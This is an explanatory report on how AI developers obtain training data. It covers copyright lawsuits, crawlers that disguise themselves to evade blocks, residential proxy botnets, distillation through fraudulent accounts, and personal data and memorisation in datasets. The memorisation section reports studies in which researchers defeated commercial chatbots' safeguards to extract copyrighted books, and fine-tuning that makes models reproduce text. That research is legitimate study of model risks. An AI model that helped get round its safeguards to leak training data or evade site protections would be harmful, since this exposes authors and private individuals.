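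In July 2026, a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over books used to train Claude. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, according to HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement*. Some authors and publishers opted out to sue separately.

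US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes, so the maximum for those books would have been about $72 billion, and Anthropic paid about 2% of that. The settlement doesn't require developers to license books, because under Alsup's ruling a developer could buy one copy of each, scan it and train on the scan.

### The first appeals ruling

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to decide a fair-use case about AI training. It ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool, not a chatbot, to compete with Thomson Reuters' legal research service, Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a judge's opinion. After Thomson Reuters refused to license its content, ROSS obtained thousands of training memos from another company that were based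 on the headnotes, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

The court found the copying "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw. ROSS also did not need them, since it could have trained on the judges' opinions, which are free to copy. Using the headnotes was easier, but the court held that this did not justify copying them, according to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

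The court also counted the licence fees that Thomson Reuters might have earned by selling headnotes as training data. Both California judges had refused to count such fees, and Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) examines this conflict. Chhabria considered the argument circular. An author could claim a lost fee for any unlicensed use, even a parody, but she is owed the fee only if the use needed a licence, which is what the court has to decide.

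Baker Botts suggests the rulings can be reconciled because lost fees may not matter when a court finds the training transformative, but may decide the case when it doesn't. In a footnote, the Third Circuit distinguished the ROSS tool, which could only return existing passages, from generative AI. Its ruling therefore leaves the main question about chatbots open, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*.

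### The news and music cases

The largest pending case combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by The New York Times, the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, Ziff Davis and others. The plaintiffs claim rights to 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a ruling in early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Both sides have asked the judge to decide fair use without a trial.

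OpenAI and Microsoft argue that training turns articles into something new and does not replace the newspapers. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the US Justice Department supports them and told the court that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability. The companies' position is strongest for pretraining, because the resulting model's output normally differs from any of the articles it was trained on, and copyright protects an author's wording but not facts.

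The publishers reply that chatbots deliver news to readers, just as newspapers do, so the purpose has not changed. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they also say that the companies' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalise without news articles. This argument resembles the Third Circuit's point about ROSS, but it may weaken the publishers' position in negotiations, since a developer will pay less for articles its model doesn't need.

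The publishers' best evidence is what the companies' executives wrote in private. In filings unsealed in September 2026, the publishers quote OpenAI's head of ChatGPT calling its products "largely substitutive", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. They also quote a memo in which a Microsoft director described the copying as perhaps the largest theft of labour in history. Microsoft responds that he was giving a personal view, according to The Indian Express' *‘Largest theft of labour’*. An employee's opinion does not settle a legal question in any case.

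The publishers also cite Microsoft's figures on how often people click through to a newspaper's site. The rate was 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. These figures are most relevant to chatbots that retrieve current articles. They are weaker evidence that pretraining on old articles reduced the newspapers' readership, and a court could reach different conclusions about retrieval and pretraining.

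Music publishers, led by Universal, Concord and ABKCO, have two suits against Anthropic. The older suit, filed in 2023, covers about 500 songs. At a hearing in October 2026, their lawyer said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for new lyrics in six months, and that such output could swamp the market. Anthropic's lawyer replied that demand for the publishers' lyrics had not fallen and that the publishers could not name a single instance of harm. The judge did not rule that day.

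The newer suit alleges that Anthropic took lyrics from shadow libraries. It covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion (Music Business Worldwide, *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*, 2026). A judge dismissed the claims on 4 November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026).

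### Getting round a lock

Some legal claims concern how a developer obtained a work, regardless of how it later used the work. US law separately forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Because the bypass is itself the offence, a developer could win on fair use and still lose a claim over the bypass.

The law bans bypassing locks on access, but for locks on copying it bans only dealing in the tools to bypass them. A developer that downloads free online videos can argue that anyone may watch them, so the website's defences restrict only copying. The owner can answer that the site gives access only through its own player, so a program that imitates the player bypasses a lock on access.

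A subscriber-only article is a clearer case, at least if the server withholds the text until the reader logs in. The news publishers allege that OpenAI staff found a "hack" to get around The New York Times' paywall, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded "ah nice". No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

Another claim concerns copyright notices, which US law forbids people to remove if they know this will help hide infringement. The tools that strip menus and footers from web pages can also strip the author's name and the notice. Both the news and music publishers allege that developers did this deliberately. Raw Story and AlterNet, two American news sites, sued OpenAI over the removal of such information. A lower court dismissed their suit, but Patton (2026) reports in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that an appeals court revived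 it on 4 December 2026. The appeals court did not decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

### Europe's opt-out

European Union copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Anyone may copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. An opt-out can therefore have legal force in the EU, while in the United States it is at most one part of an argument about fair use.

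The first generative-AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is a claim against Google by Like Company, a Hungarian publisher. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's advisers, recommended that it not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the company's articles. He added that the mining exception would generally cover training if developers met its conditions, according to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026).

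The Advocate General was less favourable to Google on the chatbot's answers, which he said may infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot got past a paywall, or if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original (Society for Computers & Law, *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*). His opinion does not bind the court, but the court usually follows its advisers and should rule within months (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*).

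Publishers welcomed his reasoning that an opt-out in ordinary language, such as a sentence in a site's terms, can count. But they object that they cannot prove a developer used their articles if the developer never discloses its training data. The European Publishers Council makes this complaint in *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026).

Two other European rulings have favoured rights holders. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had unlawfully stored German song lyrics, which ChatGPT could repeat almost word for word. The court found that the mining exception covers analysis but not this kind of memorisation. In May 2026, the Court of Justice held that countries may give publishers a right to fair compensation when platforms use their articles online (Foo, 2026, *Meta loses EU court fight over payments to news publishers*). That case was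 about snippets on Meta's platforms, not training.

Developers might try to avoid a strict country's law by training somewhere else. In the UK, Getty Images did not pursue its training claim against Stability AI, which makes image generators. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no authority because its servers were abroad, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). The court still refused to order measures against OpenAI while the case continues.

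The EU's AI Act deals with the same problem through access to the European market. It requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting opt-outs. This duty is meant to apply wherever the training took place. The Act also requires summaries of training data, and the official template asks large companies to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. A national newspaper may be able to learn from this list whether a developer used its site, but a small publisher's site could easily fall below the cut-off.

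Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when these duties began in August 2025. A provider that breaks the rules, for instance by not publishing a summary, now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

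## How is data taken without permission, and whom does it harm?

A website can enforce a ban on AI crawlers only if it can tell crawlers from readers. It relies on three main signs, all of which a crawler's operator can disguise. Volunteers who run public websites bear much of the burden of crawler traffic, some of which passes through home devices without their owners' knowledge. AI developers also accuse rivals of using fake accounts and proxies to collect answers from the accusers' chatbots.

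### How a site recognises a crawler

A request for a web page normally includes a line of text naming the program that sent it. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, uses the name GPTBot, and a site can refuse requests under that name. But nothing verifies the name, so a crawler can use an ordinary browser's name instead.

The second sign is the request's network address. Some developers publish their crawlers' addresses, which lets a site detect a crawler falsely identified as GPTBot. A supposed home computer with a data centre's address also looks suspicious. This check fails if the crawler's operator sends its requests through household internet connections.

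The third sign is behaviour. A reader opens a few pages and spends time on them, while a crawler may request thousands in a row, including old ones that hardly anyone reads. An operator can hide this pattern by spreading the requests across many addresses. A million requests from 200,000 addresses average only five each.

### Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Many crawlers obey some robots.txt rules and ignore others. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) varied these rules at Duke University and used server logs to track how 130 self-identified bots responded over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. The study covers one university and can link behaviour to an operator only if the bot identifies itself.

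A site owner who bars crawlers by name also has to know which names to list. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) checked about 5,000 popular apps built on ChatGPT and found 23 crawlers run by other companies. Few site owners would have heard of most of them.

Perplexity's chatbot answers questions using web pages. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accuses the company of using a disguised crawler on sites that had barred its declared one. According to Cloudflare, the declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day, and the disguised one made another 3 to 6 million, posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac and changing its network address to avoid blocks. The Decoder's *Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of secretly crawling sites despite explicit blocks* reports that ChatGPT, in Cloudflare's test, stopped after reading robots.txt,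 the file where a site states its rules for crawlers.

According to Search Engine Land's *AI search fight*, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare misunderstood how AI assistants work and was either seeking publicity or technically incompetent. It is debatable whether a program that fetches a page at a user's request is a crawler or more like a browser. But that would not explain why the program posed as Chrome and changed addresses, if Cloudflare's account is right. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it benefits from such accusations. The case is also about answering questions, so it is weak evidence of how developers collect training data.

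### Traffic through other people's homes

A residential proxy service routes its customers' requests through ordinary people's devices. A scraping company sends its request to the service, which passes it to a device such as a television box in someone's house. The box fetches the page and returns it by the same route. The website receives only the household's IP address, and if it blocks that address, the family may lose access too.

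Some owners agree to share their connection, often in return for a free app, though they may have ticked the consent box without reading it. Criminals use other owners' connections without permission by infecting their devices and joining them into a network called a botnet. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that one botnet, Aisuru, had infected at least 700,000 devices, such as routers and security cameras, and that its operators had changed their software to make the devices easier to rent to proxy services. A related botnet, Kimwolf, controls more than two million devices, according to DataDome's *Inside Kimwolf Traffic* (2026).

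*The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems*, by the security company Bitsight, found that 14% to 21% of the residential proxy ecosystem overlapped with known infections. Bitsight calls this a minimum and thinks the true share in some networks is close to 50%, but the higher figure is its judgement.

Proxy software can expose device owners to attack as well as slow their connections. Google's researchers found that software from IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy network, also sent traffic back to the device, which gave attackers a route to other devices in the home. iTnews' *AI data hunger feeding a shadowy proxy ecosystem* reports these findings and the company's denial that it operates or controls the BadBox botnet.

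The link between these networks and demand for AI data is less certain. Riley Kilmer, co-founder of the proxy-tracking company Spur, told KrebsOnSecurity that scrapers working for AI companies use residential proxies to reach content behind logins or inside apps. Spur counted 250 million residential proxy addresses in 90 days, but one device can have several addresses in that period. Two large providers also dispute Spur's figures for their networks. More concretely, Benjamin Brundage of Synthient, another tracking company, found that one proxy seller advertising to scraping companies had addresses that exactly matched ones he had traced to Aisuru.

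In June 2026, researchers linked Popa, a botnet of millions of television boxes, to the proxy provider NetNut. The botnet's traffic included mass data scraping, advertising fraud and account takeovers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Synthient found that most of the traffic on IPIDEA's network in one month was advertising fraud, attacks on home networks and attempts to use stolen passwords. It also found that a single high-paying customer can change the main type of traffic on a network.

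There is good evidence that proxy services use hijacked devices, and some evidence that scrapers rent them. The claim that these networks have grown mainly because of AI demand rests mostly on expert opinion, which is weak evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the clearest accusation against a named AI developer, alleging that Alibaba used residential proxies to reach Claude, but it does not establish that the proxies ran on hijacked devices.

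### The load on public sites

Crawlers can harm a site even when its content is free to copy. The bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rose by 50% between January 2024 and spring 2025, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*. Wikimedia attributes the increase largely to programs that collect openly licensed images to train AI models.

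Bots cost Wikimedia more to serve than human readers do. When Pope Leo XIV was elected in May 2025, large numbers of people opened the same article. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in five caching centres near its readers, so most of their requests never reach its two main data centres. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which are less likely to be cached, so more of their requests reach the main data centres.

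Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). If both figures describe the same requests, a bot's page view creates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. Not all of these bots work for AI companies. Wikimedia also says in The Signpost (2025) that higher baseline traffic leaves less capacity for sudden surges of human readers.

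Small open-source software projects have less capacity to spare. KrebsOnSecurity cites a LibreNews report that AI companies' bots produced as much as 97% of the traffic at some projects. That is the highest figure reported, and a project may have to guess who sent a disguised request. The volunteers who run these projects still have to pay for the bandwidth and keep the sites running.

### What the defences cost

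Some sites now use a method called proof of work, which makes each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before they show a page. The server sends a random string, and the browser looks for a number to append to it. A standard formula turns the two into a string of ones and zeros, which must begin with, say, 16 zeros. Each guess has a 1 in 2¹⁶ (65,536) chance of working, so the browser needs that many guesses on average. The server can check the answer with one calculation.

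A reader whose device makes a million guesses a second waits about 0.07 seconds. A crawler that solved the puzzle for a billion pages would need about 18,000 hours of processor time, which might cost a few hundred dollars. Making the puzzle a hundred times harder would raise that to tens of thousands of dollars, but readers would wait about seven seconds, and longer on an old phone. Proof of work is therefore most useful against simple crawlers that cannot run the puzzle's code. It also blocks readers who have turned such code off and archives that use simple crawlers.

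Other sites trap crawlers with links that readers cannot see, which lead to machine-written pages full of links to more such pages. A crawler that follows them wastes time and reveals that it is not a person. But the site has to pay to serve these pages, and an archive's crawler may also follow the links and save the pages. Some owners go further and serve corrupted pages to damage the models trained on them.

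A third method lets honest crawlers prove who they are. The operator digitally signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. An impostor cannot produce the signature without the secret key. But this does not expose a crawler that poses as a human reader, so the site still needs another way to detect disguised traffic.

If sites start admitting only approved crawlers, archives and researchers will have to ask each site for access, or ask a company such as Cloudflare that manages access to many of them. A large AI developer can negotiate for access, but a graduate student studying online news probably cannot. Hundreds of local news outlets already block the Internet Archive.

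### Why a rival's answers are valuable

Developers also collect data from each other's models. A chatbot's answers make good training data because they are already the kind of response a developer wants its own model to give, and they cost far less than answers from hired experts. The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, because a model can learn from every token of a written solution, while a pass or fail in reinforcement learning gives it very little information.

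A developer can also have a stronger model write tasks or grade its own model's attempts. Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling someone else's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and alleges that the companies got access through resellers.

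Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion. That is about half a percent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, but a very large collection of worked examples for post-training.

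Anthropic reported much higher numbers in September 2026. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
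| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The increase could reflect better detection as well as more distillation. The same report accuses MiniMax and SenseTime of obtaining users' conversations with Claude through intermediaries, but gives no totals.

Some of the alleged harm fell on the companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and saved the responses for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One DeepSeek customer's request contained working login details for a Russian government database. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' conversations through Claude, including the names and contact details of hundreds of people. The resellers' fake accounts also relied partly on stolen credit cards and on access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

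### Why distillation is hard to detect

A single distillation request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which a legitimate customer might well send. A campaign can be recognized only by its pattern, when tens of thousands of similar prompts arrive from hundreds of accounts. In the February case, accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests.

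Many of those customers only want to use Claude. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that serves Chinese professors, students, programmers and hobbyists at 70% to 90% below official prices. The resellers can charge so little partly because they sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. A developer that buys these records never has to query Claude itself, so Anthropic sees only questions from ordinary users.

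In October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had reduced the amount of Claude's reasoning collected by distillers by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This is the company's own estimate, and it cannot include extraction that goes unnoticed. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic does not know how long the safeguards will work against new methods.

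Some of the harm falls on legitimate customers. Some developers had to change their software, and Anthropic now charges for certain blocked requests. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, which could still be almost 1,000 in every million.

### How well supported are the accusations?

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the February accusations (iTnews, *Chinese AI companies 'distilled' Claude to improve own models, Anthropic says*). China's Commerce Ministry later called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). Chinese officials also said that distillation is common throughout the industry (Financial Express, *What is AI distillation*).

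Other American developers have made similar claims. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), and repeated the accusation in a memo to US lawmakers in February 2026. Google reported the same month that Chinese companies were harvesting its intellectual property through distillation, as Uren notes.

The strongest official support is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. But it lists companies and models without the underlying evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it rests on the American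 developers' own reports.

The advisory's timeline also contains an error. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 4.5 could have helped to train R1, though they might have contributed to later versions of V3. The mistake is a reason to treat the advisory's details with caution, but it does not show that the wider accusation is false.

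Several accusers agree that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale, but all of them have an interest in the matter. Anthropic, for example, uses its findings to argue for stricter controls on exporting chips to China. How much the accused companies gained is even less clear. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called their gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reports that Anthropic could not measure them precisely.

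### What the US government has done

The US government has mostly offered advice. In April 2026, the White House promised to share information, help develop good practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign companies accountable. According to Uren, by June the government had planned to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, but held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, it had not blacklisted any Chinese model developer over distillation.

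The September advisory recommends that AI companies share intelligence and watch for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. It also suggests subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That would make the stolen data less useful, but a legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing why.

### The labs' own scraping

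Critics say AI developers are inconsistent when they object to others taking their models' output, because they built those models on other people's work. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic trained on pirated books and scraped articles. The developers defend training on copyrighted text as fair use. Someone who trains a model on Claude's answers could make a similar argument, and might have an easier case, because US copyright does not protect text written entirely by a machine.

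Anthropic's complaint depends more on how the companies got access. Using stolen credit cards and false identities is fraud whatever the data is for, and ignoring a robots.txt file is not comparable. Breaking terms of service is closer to the labs' own conduct, since many websites' terms forbid scraping. If a developer buys conversations that users have knowingly sold, there may be no fraud, and the remaining dispute is whether a company can forbid others to learn from what its model writes.

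## What private or illegal material is collected, and can it come out again?

Crawlers copy whatever a page contains, including things that nobody meant to publish. Auditors have found identity documents, working passwords and links to images of child abuse in public training data. Most documents leave little trace in a trained model, but models can reproduce some text word for word, including nearly all of a few famous books.

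### What auditors found in public datasets

CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions that researchers released in 2023 for training image models. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined a random 0.1% of it. The team used software to read the text in the images and flag likely personal details. Many flags were wrong, so the team checked flagged images by eye before counting them.

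They found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates, including some children's documents. They also searched for résumés and cover letters. Of the 3,634 matching images they could download, 805 showed legible documents that did not look fake. For 168 of these, they found an online profile or news article that shared at least three details with the document. They estimate that the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000 such images. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and many applicants have no public profile. Some résumés disclosed a disability or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

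CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default to protect people, but users can turn the blurring off, and the face detector misses many faces. Hong and colleagues checked 139 images that showed faces and that linked a full name to a religion, race or sexual orientation. The detector found no face in 20 of them. They estimate that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces across the whole dataset.

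Deleting a picture from the web keeps it out of later downloads only if no other site has a copy. Researchers traced one military document containing a social security number to a social media account in the same person's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the document out of later downloads.

Text collections also contain working passwords and access keys. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of Common Crawl's December 2024 archive of 2.67 billion pages. Leon's company, Truffle Security, makes the scanner, which tests each password or key by trying to log in with it. The scan found 11,908 that worked, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The company contacted the services that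 had issued the most keys, rather than some 12,000 website owners, and worked with them to cancel or replace several thousand keys.

Leon scanned raw web pages, not the filtered data that DeepSeek trained on, so the title claims more than the scan established. Many of the keys were in the pages' code, which developers discard when they extract only the main text.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported the most serious finding, that the LAION-5B dataset linked to child sexual abuse images. LAION-5B is an earlier list of more than five billion captioned images, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The investigators checked only part of the dataset and identified more than 1,000 such images by hashing, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child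 sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). Public chats show that the dataset's makers had known it might contain such images, 404 Media reported.

The makers withdrew LAION-5B that month and released a repaired version in August 2024, without the links to the detected images. Neither step changed the copies people had already downloaded or the models they had already trained. The observatory asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete or clean it. David Thiel, who led the investigation, also said legitimate platforms could stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune (2023).

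### How much a model can store

Models memorise repeated passages most because storing them reduces the training loss most. Suppose storing a passage uses 300 bits of a model's capacity and reduces the loss by 300 bits each time the passage appears. If the passage appears a thousand times, storing it reduces the total loss by 300,000 bits but still uses only 300 bits of capacity. A larger model has more capacity, so it can also store passages that appear less often.

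Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token from a list of 2,048, so a token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information and a sequence carries 704. No general rule helps a model to predict random tokens, so it can do better than 704 bits only by storing the sequence:

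stored bits = 704 − Σ (−log₂ p(token))

A model's total loss on a sequence is the sum of its losses on each token, measured in bits. If a sequence contains 704 bits of information and the loss is 200 bits after training, the model has stored the other 504. The team added up the stored bits over the whole dataset, then used larger and larger datasets until the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

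Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter from earlier research, but a test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes at 4 bytes per token, nearly 17,000 times as much. (Morris and colleagues put a corpus of this size at 7 terabytes, which looks too low for uncompressed text but would still be about 2,000 times the model's capacity.)

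A model that can predict English text needs far less than 4 bytes to store each token. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.94 is equivalent to 2.8 bits per token. At that rate, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 10 billion tokens, which is only 0.07% of the corpus but equals nearly 80,000 novels of 100,000 words each. The same capacity could instead hold more than 100 million random 40-character access keys, so limited capacity does not protect a secret that appears often.

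These are upper limits, because a real model also uses its capacity for grammar and general facts. They are also extrapolations, since the largest model in the capacity test had about 20 million parameters. Using the lower estimate of 0.8 bits would reduce them all by more than three-quarters.

### From fragments to whole books

Researchers usually show that a model has memorised a text by getting the model to reproduce it, which they call extraction. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the earliest studies, beginning in 2021, recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages, some rare or sensitive, and that later studies extracted more from larger models and from text repeated in the training data. In 2023, researchers extracted training text, including personal information, from ChatGPT by getting round its safeguards. Others gave image generators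 captions from the training data and got back pictures almost identical to the originals.

These studies recovered short passages or single pictures. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested how much of a whole book a model had stored, using 200 books and 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. For overlapping passages throughout each book, they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of the 50 tokens' probabilities, so even a model that gives every correct token a 90% chance has only a 0.5% chance of producing them all. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%.

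Most models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on a collection that included these books, had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. It produced a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter novel when given only the first few words. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some books and not others. One plausible reason is that people copy and quote famous books all over the web.

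That study tested models that anyone can download and run without safeguards, so it did not show whether books could also be extracted from commercial chatbots. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers prompted the models with a short passage from each book's opening, and for two models they first had to defeat the safeguards. The table gives the share of the first Harry Potter novel that they recovered in one run with each model.

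| Model | Had to defeat safeguards? | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. The novel was also unusually easy to extract. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. They told the developers in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after that, but the results do not show how newer models behave.

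*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a later study by Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), claimed much more extensive reproduction. The team fine-tuned three commercial models, training them further on a small set of examples, to expand plot summaries into full passages. Given summaries of other books, the models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some of those books, including single runs of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone was enough to make the models reproduce text by unrelated authors.

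In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the two previous studies, calls the headline measure invalid. The measure counts any run of five matching words, while researchers normally require about 37 because short phrases often match by chance. The team that used the measure also generated about 100 times as much text as each book contains, which made chance matches more likely. The summaries could also reveal the book's wording, though the team removed phrases that appeared in them.

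Liu and colleagues' own breakdown supports much of this criticism. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the average coverage was 48.5% of a book. Runs of five to nine words made up more than three-quarters of that coverage, while runs of at least 50 words made up 5.6% of it, or roughly 3% of an average book. But chance does not explain all of the coverage. GPT-4o's coverage was only 7.4% before fine-tuning, and Cooper accepts the long runs as real extraction. In the most extreme case, runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline*.

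### Was a document in the corpus?

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular document, without trying to reproduce it. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the document and guesses that the document was in the corpus if the loss is below a cut-off. This works when the model has learned the document's exact wording, but fails when the document has barely changed the model, because the loss then depends mostly on how predictable the text is. A page of stock phrases may have a low loss even if the model was never trained on it.

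Morris and colleagues tested whether they could tell if a given document was in the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, their score fell from 0.96 with 19 million training examples to 0.71 with 77 million and 0.55 with 171 million. They expect the test to fail on an average document once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has trained on nearly 1,900 per parameter.

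This applies to average documents and to the simple test, but it can still be obvious that a model has memorized a much-copied novel. On smaller datasets, the team could sometimes identify training documents almost perfectly (a score of 0.97) even when they could extract none. Failing to extract a document is therefore poor evidence that the developer did not use it. Neither test is likely to give a useful answer to most people whose résumé or blog post is in a large corpus, so they depend on the developer to disclose its data.

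### What the remedies cost

GAO notes that developers can remove personal data before training, for instance by leaving out sites that collect it. The CommonPool audit shows how much automatic tools can miss. Hong and colleagues cite research in which removing some personal details led a model to memorise others that remained.

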